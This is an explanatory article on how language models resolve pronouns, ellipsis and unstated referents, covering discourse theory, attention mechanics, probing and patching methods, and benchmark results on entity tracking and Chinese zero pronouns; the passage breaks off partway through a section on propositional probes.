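# Anaphora and reference tracking in language models: how a model recovers a term that is not stated

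## Pronouns, omitted words and how a transformer reads a conversation

Anaphora is the use of an expression, such as the pronoun "she", whose meaning depends on another expression, usually an earlier one. People use anaphora constantly to avoid repeating names, including when they type questions to a language model. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next word of a text and writes by picking one word after another. Nearly all current language models use a neural-network design called the transformer. To continue a conversation sensibly, the model has to identify who "she" is, and sometimes a thing that no word in the conversation names.

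Suppose a user tells an assistant, "My grandmother was prescribed warfarin," an anticoagulant (a drug that slows blood clotting). The user then asks, "Can she take it with ibuprofen?", and later, "And how often?" Neither question contains "grandmother" or "warfarin", yet the right answer depends on the drug. The NHS's *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements* advises against ibuprofen for anyone on warfarin unless a doctor has agreed to it, because the combination makes bleeding more likely. The 2026 review *Prevention of Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Patients Receiving Direct Oral Anticoagulants* cites a Danish cohort of 51,794 patients on oral anticoagulants, in which those who also took anti-inflammatories of ibuprofen's class had about twice the rate of gastrointestinal bleeding. An assistant that took "it" to mean a harmless tablet could wrongly answer yes.

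### The linguistic terms

The referent of an expression is the person, thing or idea it stands for. "My grandmother" and "she" in the next message corefer, meaning that they have the same referent, a particular woman. "She" is the anaphor and "my grandmother" is its antecedent, the expression that supplies its meaning. Likewise, "warfarin" is the antecedent of "it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anaphora* treats this as the simple case, in which the pronoun just inherits the referent of its antecedent. But "this" can stand for everything a previous sentence asserted. In "Every male lawyer believes he is smart", on the usual reading, "he" refers to nobody in particular and works like a variable in logic. An anaphor can also come before the name it depends on, as in "If she doesn't show up soon, Jane will be disqualified", which linguists call cataphora.

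"And how often?" is an ellipsis. The speaker has left out words that the grammar needs, including the pronouns, and the listener restores something like "can she take it". The question could be about the warfarin, the ibuprofen or both together, and the words alone don't show which. A zero pronoun is a smaller omission of the same sort, in which the speaker drops only a pronoun. English seldom allows this, but speakers of many languages prefer it. A Japanese speaker could put the second question as "Ibupurofen to issho ni nomemasu ka", roughly "ibuprofen with together can-take?", with neither "she" nor "it".

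In *Discourse Referents* (1969), Lauri Karttunen considered what a machine would have to do to read a text and answer questions about it. It would need to keep a record for each individual the text mentions, add whatever the text says about that individual, and recognise when a new one appears. He thought such a machine was impractical at the time, but the idea led him to a definition. A phrase establishes a discourse referent if it allows a later pronoun or definite phrase to refer to the same individual. "It is black" can follow "Bill has a car" but not "Bill doesn't have a car", because only the first establishes a referent for "it". The individual need not exist, since "Bill saw a unicorn" allows a later sentence to mention "the unicorn".

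Hans Kamp and Irene Heim independently turned this idea into formal theories in the early 1980s. In Kamp's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory* (2007) describes it, a hearer builds up a structure with two parts, a set of discourse referents and a set of conditions on them. The first message about the grandmother would give

$$[x, y : \text{grandmother}(x),\ \text{warfarin}(y),\ \text{prescribed}(x, y)]$$

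The question then adds referents $v$ for "she", $w$ for "it" and $z$ for ibuprofen, with the condition that $v$ takes $w$ with $z$. The hearer resolves the two pronouns by setting $v = x$ and $w = y$. Research on language models has names for two parts of this process. Entity tracking is keeping account of which entities a text has introduced and what is currently true of each. Binding is representing that an attribute belongs to one entity and not to another in the same text, for example that the prescription belongs to the grandmother and not to a grandfather mentioned two sentences later. Kamp's theory describes the representation an interpreter should end up with, but experiments are needed to find out whether a network that has only learned to predict words builds anything like it, and in what form.

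### Three degrees of absence

The word "warfarin" can be missing from a question in three ways. The first is that a pronoun replaces it, as in "Can she take it with ibuprofen?" The pronoun at least marks where a referent belongs, and it narrows the search because "it" is singular and normally does not stand for a person.

In "And how often?" the term is omitted with no word in its place, so the only sign of the gap is that the sentence is incomplete. But the name still appears in an earlier turn, so a model can in principle recover it from there.

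Suppose the conversation had instead opened with the question "Can my grandmother take ibuprofen with the anticoagulant named after a Wisconsin research foundation?" The drug is warfarin, but its name appears nowhere in the conversation. According to WARF's *Of Rats and Men*, the biochemist Karl Paul Link coined "warfarin" from WARF, the initials of the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, and "coumarin", the parent compound. A model can identify the drug from the description only if training stored that fact in its weights, the numbers that stay fixed while it runs. Researchers call warfarin a bridge entity here because the answer depends on it even though the question doesn't name it.

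A pronoun's referent may not be named earlier in the text. In "Few students came to the party. They were busy studying", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "they" are the students who stayed away, whom no phrase in the text refers to. Hockenmaier's lecture notes, *CS447 Natural Language Processing*, give a related example without a pronoun: "I went to the student union. The food court was really crowded." The food court has not been mentioned before, but a listener who knows what student unions are like accepts it at once. Readers need both the earlier text and general knowledge to understand examples like these. An unstated referent is one that the words under consideration do not name, and it always matters whether its name appears earlier in the context or nowhere in it.

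### What the model receives

A chat window shows separate messages, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software joins the messages and adds special tokens, called role markers, that show where the user's turn starts and ends and where the assistant's turn starts. The model computes a vector (a list of numbers) at each marker, as it does at every other position in the sequence. It uses the vector at the end of the marker that opens the assistant's turn to compute the probabilities for the first word of the reply, so any information that word depends on must have reached this position by then. This constrains a model less if it writes out its reasoning before it answers, because it can write an unstated term such as "warfarin" in the text and read it back from there.

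In left-to-right modelling, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) also call "causal" or "autoregressive" in *Speech and Language Processing*, a transformer can use only the current token and the ones before it at each position. The vectors at "warfarin" in the first message therefore depend only on the text up to that word, and they do not change when the user later mentions ibuprofen. Anything the later question requires must either be in those vectors already or be computed at later positions. Because "grandmother" comes before "warfarin", the vector at "warfarin" can carry the information that a grandmother is involved, but the vector at "grandmother" can carry nothing about warfarin. In the cataphoric sentence about Jane, the model can connect the pronoun to the name only at "Jane" or afterwards.

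### Layers, the residual stream and attention

The model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so that the vector at a given position is a running total. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. If $x_j^{l}$ is the vector at position $j$ on entering layer $l$, then

$$x_j^{l+1} = x_j^{l} + a_j^{l} + m_j^{l}$$

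where $a_j^l$ is the output of the attention heads and $m_j^l$ the output of a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network works on one position at a time. Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions, so any fetching of an antecedent has to go through them.

A head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to produce three kinds of smaller vectors: a query $q_j$ at the current position, and a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ at every position up to and including the current one. The query and the keys determine how much weight each position gets, and the head copies the values.

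$$\alpha_{ji} = \frac{\exp(q_j \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le j} \exp(q_j \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})} \qquad\qquad z_j = \sum_{i \le j} \alpha_{ji}\, v_i$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The first formula, a softmax, turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to one. A final matrix converts $z_j$ back to the size of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream at position $j$.

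Some invented numbers show how this works for "it". In "Can she take it with ibuprofen?" the pronoun comes before "ibuprofen", so no head can carry information from "ibuprofen" to the pronoun. Suppose the user spells out the last question as "And how often can she take it?" Both drug names now come before the pronoun. Let the query at "it" be (2, 1, 0, 1), so $d = 4$ and $\sqrt{d} = 2$, and consider only three of the earlier words.

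| Earlier word | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grandmother | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.035 |
| warfarin | (2, 1, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.705 |
| ibuprofen | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.260 |

If the value at "warfarin" is (1, 0, 0, 0), at "ibuprofen" (0, 1, 0, 0) and at "grandmother" (0, 0, 1, 0), the head's output is (0.705, 0.260, 0.035, 0). The head adds this weighted blend to the residual stream at "it" rather than choosing a single antecedent. The blend is mostly the value from "warfarin", with a fair amount from "ibuprofen", and later layers may shift it further toward one candidate or leave it as it is. With the same query and keys in the original question, where the head cannot attend to "ibuprofen", the attention weights would be 0.953 on "warfarin" and 0.047 on "grandmother".

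Real heads can behave somewhat like this. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, gave the small open-weight model Qwen3-1.7B sentence openings such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at". In one head at layer 13, "her" attends to "Mary" and "he" attends to "John". This pattern alone doesn't establish that the model has resolved the pronouns, because attention weights show only which positions a head read from. They don't show what information it copied, since by layer 13 the vector at "Mary" holds a good deal besides the name, or whether that information affected the next word. Much of the research literature addresses these two questions, mainly with four methods.

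### Probes, patching and the logit lens

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a specific piece of information from a model's activations, the vectors it computes while it runs. To test whether the residual-stream vector at "it" encodes which drug the word refers to, they would collect that vector from many conversations, label each with the drug, and train a classifier, often a linear one, to predict the label. If the probe does well on conversations it has not seen, the vector contains the information in a form the classifier can extract, but the model does not necessarily use it. A powerful probe may also work out the answer from information that the model never combined, so careful studies keep the probe simple and compare it with a control, such as a probe for arbitrary labels. Failure is also hard to interpret, because the information may be at another position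 or in a form the probe cannot read.

Activation patching tests for use. Researchers run the model on two texts, replace a chosen activation in one run with the corresponding activation from the other, and see what happens to the output. One text could say that the grandmother takes warfarin and the other that she takes paracetamol. If moving the vector at "it" from the paracetamol run into the warfarin run shifts the answer about ibuprofen from no to yes, then that vector carries information on which the answer depends. Dang and colleagues express the size of such an effect as the percentage change in the probability of a target word:

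$$M = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{original}}}{P_{\text{original}}} \times 100$$

A fall from 0.60 to 0.45 gives $M = -25$. They also use a stricter variant, path patching, which holds the later components at their original values so that only the direct effect of the patched component remains. Patching has its own limitations. A whole vector carries many pieces of information, so a change in the answer does not by itself show which one caused it. The transplanted vector may also create a combination of activations that never arises in normal use. If the model has stored the same information in two places, patching one of them may have no effect.

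Interchange intervention accuracy measures how well a specific hypothesis predicts the results of patching, which is also called interchange intervention. Researchers write down a simple procedure that they suspect the model follows, such as "find the drug that 'it' stands for, then look up its interactions", and claim that a certain activation acts as the variable "the drug that 'it' stands for". They use the procedure to predict the output after every swap. The accuracy is the share of patched runs whose output matches the prediction, so 180 matches in 200 runs give 0.90. A high score, well above chance, is good evidence that the activation behaves like the variable on the texts tested. It is weaker evidence for the procedure itself, because a different procedure may predict the same outputs, and weaker still if the researchers searched many locations until one fitted. Work on lookbacks,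 in which a pointer at a later token matches an address at an earlier one, relies heavily on this measure.

The logit lens shows what a model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer. A transformer's final step converts the last residual-stream vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the lens applies that step to a vector from an earlier layer. With the question about the Wisconsin foundation, one could check whether "warfarin" rises in the ranking at some middle layer although it appears nowhere in the text. If it does, the vector already points in the direction that would favour saying the word. Patching can then test whether the model uses that vector to work out the answer. If "warfarin" doesn't rise, that is only weak evidence that the model hasn't recovered the term, especially in early layers, which may store information in a format that the final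 step cannot translate. The lens also scores single tokens, so if the vocabulary splits "warfarin" into pieces and the first is "war", a high score for "war" could indicate the start of "warfarin" or "warning", or just the word "war".

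## Behavioural tests of entity tracking and omitted pronouns

A behavioural test gives a model a text, asks questions about it and scores the answers, without looking at the activations. It is hard to write questions that a model cannot answer by a shortcut. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, found such shortcuts when they rechecked a 2021 experiment by Belinda Li and colleagues. The texts described seven beakers of coloured liquid, followed by instructions to pour or drain them, and a probe recovered the final contents of 75–76% of the beakers from the models' activations. But each instruction affects at most two beakers. In 62.7% of cases the beaker still held its initial contents, and in many others an instruction to drain it made the answer obvious. Kim and Schuster counted 87.6% of the cases as trivial for one of these two reasons. The probe was right in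 3.1% of the remaining cases.

### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster's own test describes seven numbered boxes, each holding up to three objects, and then up to twelve operations that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains". A miniature version would be:

> Box 1 contains the key. Box 2 contains the map and the cup. Move the map from Box 2 to Box 1. Remove the key from Box 1. Box 1 contains …

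The correct answer is "the map". A model that copied the opening description would output "the key", and one that listed everything ever placed in Box 1 would output "the key and the map".

A program picked the objects at random from 100 common nouns, so knowing that eggs tend to end up in bowls doesn't help. There is also no instruction to empty a box, since a model could ignore everything before such an instruction. An answer counts as correct only if it names every object in the box and no others. Kim and Schuster reported accuracy separately by the number of operations that had affected the box, since a model only has to copy the answer if no operation has changed the box. For comparison, they used a fairly strong form of guessing that picks up to three objects mentioned in the same clause as the box.

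GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, and the much smaller Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description. Only text-davinci-003, from OpenAI's later GPT-3.5 series, consistently did better than guessing. After seven operations on a box, it still listed the contents perfectly in more than a quarter of cases.

Two harder versions of the task come closer to anaphora. One adds an operation that moves "the contents" of one box to another, so the model must recover from earlier text which objects those are. In the other, the boxes may hold a big brain and a small brain, and the text says just "the brain" whenever the box holds only one. On both versions, text-davinci-003 did better than guessing after few operations, but its advantage shrank quickly as operations accumulated. Kim and Schuster also trained T5, a small model, directly on the task. It became nearly perfect on the ordinary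 version, and almost all its mistakes on the harder ones involved operations whose wording left out information that the model had to recover from context.

### Training on code

GPT-3.5 differed from GPT-3 in that OpenAI had trained it on a large amount of computer code and had tuned most versions with human feedback. One version, code-davinci-002, was trained on code but not tuned with human feedback, and it also outperformed every GPT-3 model. Kim and Schuster suggested that training on code helps a model track entities because a programmer has to know what each variable currently holds.

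OpenAI had published little about its training data, so the link between code training and entity tracking was partly guesswork. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) tested it in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* by comparing open models with versions that their developers had trained further on code. Code Llama clearly beat Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-Coder beat DeepSeek at 7 billion. The gains were small for the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama and for CodeGemma. Extra training on mathematics brought no consistent benefit. The best model, a version of Code Llama 70B tuned to follow instructions, reached 64.9% on boxes affected by at least one operation. The breakdown by operations matters because a model can score well on untouched boxes and badly on the others, as the original Llama 7B did with 97.9% and 4.3%.

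The pairs are good evidence that more training on code helps with this task, but weaker evidence that the code itself is responsible. The code models were also trained for longer, and no model in the comparison was trained on the same amount of extra ordinary prose.

### Short stories and human readers

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) was the first study to measure how well people do at such tasks. It used short stories instead of numbered boxes. In one story, Sophia is tidying her room. She puts a key in a basket, notices a photo there, moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag, and glances out of the window. The task is to say where the key is. The stories have five levels of complexity, from one object in one place to four objects across four places.

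The 48 human participants saw only the first four levels, because a pilot had shown that the fourth was already demanding. They had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 to answer. They got 75.3% right when they answered in their own words and 79.3% when they chose between two options. Both averages leave out participants who scored below 50% on that task, seven people in one case and five in the other, and would be somewhat lower with them included. Accuracy on open answers fell from 87.2% at the first level to 65.0% at the fourth. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference, so people seem to have struggled with the number of things to follow.

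For models, the counterpart of choosing between two options is a comparison of probabilities. The researchers append a correct and an incorrect ending to the story, for instance one in which Sophia later takes the key from the box and one in which she takes it from the basket. They then add up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of each ending:

$$S = \sum_t \log P(w_t \mid \text{story}, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

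The model passes if the correct ending has the higher $S$, so random guessing would pass 50% of the time. A score of −14.2 for the correct ending and −15.0 for the incorrect one would be a pass, even though the model might never write either ending on its own.

On this measure the Pythia models, an open family in many sizes, improved steadily from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. They reached the human level at 410 million. Two models of about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, stayed near the ceiling at every level of complexity, including the fifth. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of that on the ordinary stories when the objects were nonsense words such as "pothlard", or when a volcano or justice replaced the key.

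The claim about 410 million parameters depends entirely on comparing probabilities. When Drożdż and Heilbron asked base models (models that have only learned to predict text) to name the location in one word, the models scored at or below chance. Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, can answer such questions. The tuned versions of OLMo 2, another open family, scored 55.3% at 1 billion parameters and 93.5% at 32 billion, but only 65.6% at 13 billion. Tuning did not improve scores on the probability comparison, and at 1 billion parameters it lowered them from 88.5% to 78.0%. Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that base models already track the objects and that tuning teaches them to express what they track.

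That is plausible, but some of the comparisons are easier than they look. In the published example for the simplest level, Dora puts a photo in a bag, and the incorrect ending has her take it out of a drawer that hasn't been mentioned. A model could pass by favouring words it has already seen. One of the two third-level examples has the same flaw, because its incorrect ending has a key come out of a box that hasn't been mentioned. The other third-level example and the second-level example avoid this because their incorrect endings use a container from the story.

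### Why the two tasks disagree

A model with 175 billion parameters failed one test of entity tracking, while a model more than 400 times smaller reached the human level on another. Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of question. Drożdż and Heilbron ask where an object is, while the boxes task requires a model to list what a box contains. In all of Drożdż and Heilbron's published examples, the answer is the last container into which somebody put the object, so a model only has to find the clause that names it. To list a box's contents, a model has to find every object that ever went in and check whether each has since left. The task starts with seven boxes and about fourteen objects, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. The scoring widens the gap further, because a model that guesses between two endings is right half the time but would seldom guess a list of objects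 correctly.

Drożdż and Heilbron's results with stories show that a model can follow a few objects through a paragraph without special training on code. These results do not refute the finding about code, because the training data of both Pythia and OLMo 2 included some code, and Drożdż and Heilbron say that they cannot isolate its effect.

The claim that a model "exceeds human performance" also needs care, because a transformer can attend to every word of the story while it answers, whereas the participants worked from memory under time pressure. Kim and Schuster thought that hardly anyone could keep track of seven boxes from memory, but they did their own task easily when they could reread the text.

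### Omitted pronouns in Chinese

The box and story tests usually name the object when it moves, but Chinese speakers often leave out even the pronoun. A speaker can answer "Did you see Bill today?" with "Kànjiàn le", the verb "see" with a particle marking completion, and the listener supplies "I" and "him". *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?* (Li, Chen and He, 2026) cites a count from translated dialogues in which about 26% of the English pronouns had no counterpart in the Chinese. The paper tests seven models on 172 documents containing 3,607 of these omitted, or "zero", pronouns, and splits the problem into stages.

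| Task | What the model must do | Lowest score (%) | Highest score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Find the places where a pronoun is missing | 3.2 (Qwen3-4B) | 37.6 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Referentiality | Decide whether the missing pronoun has a specific referent | 35.6 (Qwen3-8B) | 58.6 (o4-mini) |
| Type of reference | Say whether the antecedent comes earlier, later or not at all | 21.0 (Qwen3-4B) | 45.9 (o4-mini) |
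| Resolution, multiple choice | Pick the antecedent from a list | 18.7 (Qwen3-4B) | 24.5 (Qwen3-235B) |
| Resolution, open question | Name the antecedent | 25.3 (Qwen3-4B) | 32.0 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Resolution, grouping | Sort all mentions by referent | 4.7 (GPT-4.1-mini) | 37.7 (DeepSeek-V3.2) |
| Translation | Render the missing pronoun correctly in English | 35.3 (Qwen3-4B) | 43.6 (DeepSeek-V3.2) |

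The scores for multiple choice, open questions and translation are plain accuracies. The others are F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ (the share of the model's answers that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of the right answers that it finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose a text has twenty zero pronouns and a model marks ten places, five of them correctly. Then $P = 0.5$, $R = 0.25$ and F1 is 0.33, which is close to the best identification F1 in the study.

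Six of the seven models also treated almost every zero pronoun as referring to someone or something specific, though some refer to anyone at all, like the missing subject in a notice telling people to take off their shoes before entering a room. Multiple-choice scores were especially low on conversations, where a person may be referred to for several lines only by pronouns, stated or omitted. In these, the models tended to pick a proper name from the list even when it belonged to somebody else.

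Li and colleagues' translation test gives the most informative result. When they marked the position of each zero pronoun in the Chinese text, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 35.6% to 79.0%, and o4-mini's from 38.1% to 77.8%. Just telling DeepSeek-R1 that the text contained zero pronouns raised its accuracy to 54.9%. So much of the difficulty is in noticing that a word is missing, which a model doesn't have to do when the pronoun is written. Earlier tests often left out this step too. Novák, Dohnalová and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Third Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, describe a yearly competition that had until then given the competing systems the empty positions, a set-up they call "rather artificial".

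Yet the resolution questions also marked the omitted pronoun's position, and DeepSeek-R1 named the right antecedent only 32% of the time. This score may be lower than the translation score partly because "he" can be the correct English pronoun even if the model has identified the wrong man, while the answer to an open question must refer to the right one. The scoring also differed, since two bilingual annotators judged the translations on a sample of 120 sentences.

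Li and colleagues left out the most expensive reasoning models, so the scores are not an upper limit for 2026 models. They also report no human scores, and say that even trained linguists find identification and referentiality hard. A model with an F1 of 38% may therefore be closer to a careful reader than it appears.

### Distant and ambiguous referents

In a long conversation, the referent may be many turns back, with a more recent candidate in between. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) includes 35 tasks of this kind in a Chinese benchmark for chatbots. In one, the user explains how to handle tickets about refund evidence, later brings up a ticket about resubmitting documents, and then asks whether "it" still goes that way. "It" refers to the earlier rule. An answer about the wrong ticket scores zero, even if its details are good.

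Ye and colleagues tested 22 model configurations on these tasks in July 2026. Grok 4.5 scored highest, at 78.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.6%, GPT-5.5 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 67.9%, and the lowest score was 20.8%. When models erred, they typically chose the recent candidate. Five of the models can run with or without written reasoning before the answer, and all five did better with it. Qwen 3.6 Plus, for example, rose from 32.8% to 45.3%. One would expect this if reasoning lets a model write down the referent's name and read it back. The scores don't measure how often these models err in ordinary conversations, because Ye and colleagues chose the 35 tasks from a pool of 700 partly for their difficulty. The RUFF dataset also uses distractors, to test whether a model keeps using the pronoun a text has introduced for someone.

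Pronouns may not be the main problem for models in dialogue. In *PragWorld* (2025), a benchmark of short conversations, models handled 47 of 71 cases with anaphora correctly (66%) and 72 of 129 cases without it (56%). The samples are too small to show that anaphora is easier, but the results don't suggest that it is harder.

Sometimes the context does not settle what the user means. "And how often?" in the conversation about warfarin and ibuprofen could refer to either drug, and a good assistant would ask which one. *Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice such ambiguity, using 1,930 English sentences about two people. In "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question", "he" is almost certainly Matthew. About half of the sentences are ambiguous, like one in which a sister-in-law texts Amanda "because she is moving abroad soon". The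 two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, answered on the same five-point scale as human participants in an earlier study, from "definitely" one person through "mostly ambiguous" to "definitely" the other.

On the clear sentences, GPT-4o chose or leaned towards the intended person 79.5% of the time, slightly more often than people did (76.8%). Llama did so only 43.1% of the time, largely because it called so many clear sentences ambiguous. When the sentences were ambiguous, people's answers changed a great deal, GPT-4o's shifted slightly towards "mostly ambiguous", and Llama's hardly changed. Shore and colleagues conclude that the models can resolve clear pronouns and can flag ambiguous ones, but not both under the same instructions. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may balance the two tasks better. GPT-4o also showed a gender bias. Counting only "definitely" answers, it was right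 on 52.3% of the clear sentences about men and 34.9% of those about women, while people did about equally well on both.

### What the scores measure

*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) gives reasons not to read all these percentages as measurements of one ability. The best-known pronoun test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, uses pairs of sentences such as "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset" and "Jim comforted Kevin because he was so upset". Changing the verb changes who "he" refers to. Researchers have regarded these sentences as unusually hard because no rule of grammar determines the referent, so a system that does well on them would be expected to do well on ordinary pronouns too.

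Porada compared Llama 3.1 70B and Maverick, a specialised system for linking expressions that corefer. Llama answered from a prompt with 32 examples. It was more accurate on the Winograd sentences, scoring 0.82 to Maverick's 0.71. The order reversed on pronouns from naturally occurring English, where Maverick scored 0.90 to Llama's 0.84 in one collection and 0.94 to 0.88 in another. A combination of the two systems matched or beat the better one on all three tests, so they must have failed on different sentences. Some Winograd sentences may have been in Llama's training data, but the reversal held for collections where Porada thinks this is unlikely.

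Annotators also disagree about what counts as coreference. If a passage says that thawing ground destroys trees and then that trees fall into holes, annotators for one widely used collection, PreCo, link the two uses of "trees". Annotators for another, OntoNotes, usually do not link general terms of this kind. A system trained on OntoNotes therefore loses marks on PreCo for following the OntoNotes convention. Li and colleagues took their correct answers from the Chinese part of OntoNotes, so their scores partly measure agreement with its guidelines.

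Even a perfectly valid test would not reveal how a model arrives at its answers. A model could answer "The key is in the box" by updating a record of where everything is after each sentence, or by searching for the last clause that moved the key. Kim and Schuster concede that GPT-3.5 might owe its success to some other skill, such as a better grasp of how the parts of a sentence combine. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined models' internal computations in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* to decide between such explanations for the boxes task.

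## Probing: what can be read from a model's activations

To probe a model for information about an entity, researchers need texts whose facts they already know and a classifier too simple to work out those facts by itself, and they must choose which activations to read. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, combined these in the beaker experiment that Kim and Schuster later rechecked. Li and colleagues studied BART and T5, two early transformers with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Every token in the encoder can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, unlike in a left-to-right model.

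### Beakers and text adventures

In the beaker dataset, Alchemy, the opening description has a fixed form ("the first beaker has 2 green, the second beaker has 2 red"), but people wrote the instructions that follow. The second dataset comes from TextWorld, a program that generates text adventures in which a player opens chests and picks up keys. Some facts in these games are unknown, such as whether an old key fits a door that the player hasn't tried.

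Li and colleagues trained the models to continue such texts, froze their weights and then trained a probe with three parts. The first turns a candidate fact into a vector, by running a sentence like "the second beaker has 2 red" through the same encoder and averaging the result. The second picks out the tokens where the fact ought to be recorded. For a beaker, these are the tokens of its opening description. The third is a linear classifier, which for Alchemy chooses the candidate $\phi$ with the highest score:

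$$\hat{\phi} = \arg\max_{\phi}\; e_\phi \cdot W h_b$$

Here $e_\phi$ is the vector for the candidate fact, $h_b$ is the average activation over the description of beaker $b$, and $W$ is a matrix learned by the probe. The probe therefore predicts a beaker's final contents from the activations at the words that give its initial contents. Those activations can encode the final contents only because the encoder lets those words attend to the later instructions.

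| Method | Beakers right, Alchemy (%) | Entities right, TextWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 95.2 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 74.5 |
| Assume that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 74.1 |
| Guess the most frequent final state | 32.4 | 81.8 |

The probe counts as right about an entity only if it gets every fact about that entity right. The probe on T5 was right about every entity in 14.3% of the Alchemy texts and 53.8% of the TextWorld texts. When T5 had no extra training on Alchemy and TextWorld, the probe's accuracy per entity was only one to three percentage points lower, so most of what the probe read came from T5's general training.

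Li and colleagues also edited the activations to test whether the decoder used them. They wrote two texts with the same description of the beakers, then ended one with an instruction to empty the first beaker and the other with an instruction to empty the second. In the activations from the first text, they replaced those at the second beaker's description with the corresponding activations from the second text. If the activations record contents, this mixture represents a situation in which both beakers are empty, and the model should not then pour from either. With the mixture, 75.4% of T5's next instructions were consistent with two empty beakers, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unedited texts.

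### How much of this was tracking

Kim and Schuster rechecked the results and found that nearly all of the probe's success on the beakers came from the trivial cases (untouched or drained beakers), of which it got 86.8% right. They found a similar problem in TextWorld, where some facts are the same in every game, such as the chest of drawers being in the bedroom. Giving the most common answer from the training data, without looking at the game, scored 88.5%, compared with 81.8% for Li and colleagues' own guessing baseline.

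They also pointed out that the editing experiment always used an instruction to drain a beaker completely. The word "drain" may have changed the activations for the beaker's description without the model having computed what the beaker contained.

Some of the evidence still holds. On TextWorld, the probe on T5 made only about a quarter as many errors as the better baseline (3.1% against 11.5%). Even if the edit transferred only a mark for "drained", the encoder had put that mark on the description of the right beaker, and the decoder had used it. This requires linking a later mention of a beaker to an earlier one, which is a simple form of coreference. The experiments don't support the claim that these models work out the new contents of a beaker after several pours. The probe's failure doesn't rule that out, but *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) also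 found that models looked worse when tested on their predictions than when probed, and concluded that the models either did not represent the state of the world or did not use it.

### Control tasks

A probe may also score well because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn in this way. Their main example was labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech, from the activations of ELMo, a language model older than BART and T5. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. Nothing in the language model's training could have prepared it for these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

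$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the network could have reached its score largely by memorising words. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

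These control tasks would not have exposed the problem with the beakers, which lay in the texts rather than in the probe. Li and colleagues did run a comparable check by reading facts about one entity from the tokens of another. In Alchemy, probing the wrong beaker's tokens was barely better than guessing. In TextWorld, probing T5 on the wrong object's tokens gave 93.2%, compared with 94.6% on the right object's. This is consistent with the criticism that many of the TextWorld facts were predictable anyway.

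*Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) builds its control by changing the meaning of the text instead of the labels on words. Jin and Rinard trained a small transformer on programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training data included the robot's start and end positions but not the positions in between, which the probe had to recover. They trained the probe once on the positions that follow from the real commands, and once on those that follow from an invented language in which the same commands do other things. The probe did better with the real rules. If the invented rules are at least as easy to learn, that advantage must come from the language model. The method needs a plausible alternative meaning for every text, which is easy to invent for a toy language but hard for English.

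### From words to statements

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tried to decode every fact a short text states about two people. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the output should be WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). They used 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations, which allow 4,260 possible statements. They decoded the words separately and then worked out which belong together, rather than training a probe for each statement. The model was Tulu-2-13b, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 with 40 layers.

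The first step is to find the names and attributes. To detect countries, for example, Feng and colleagues averaged the layer-20 activations at the tokens where each country appears, then subtracted the average over all countries. This gives one direction per country. The probe takes the dot product of an activation with each direction and outputs the country with the highest value, or nothing if no value exceeds a threshold. They built the probes for names, foods and occupations the same way.

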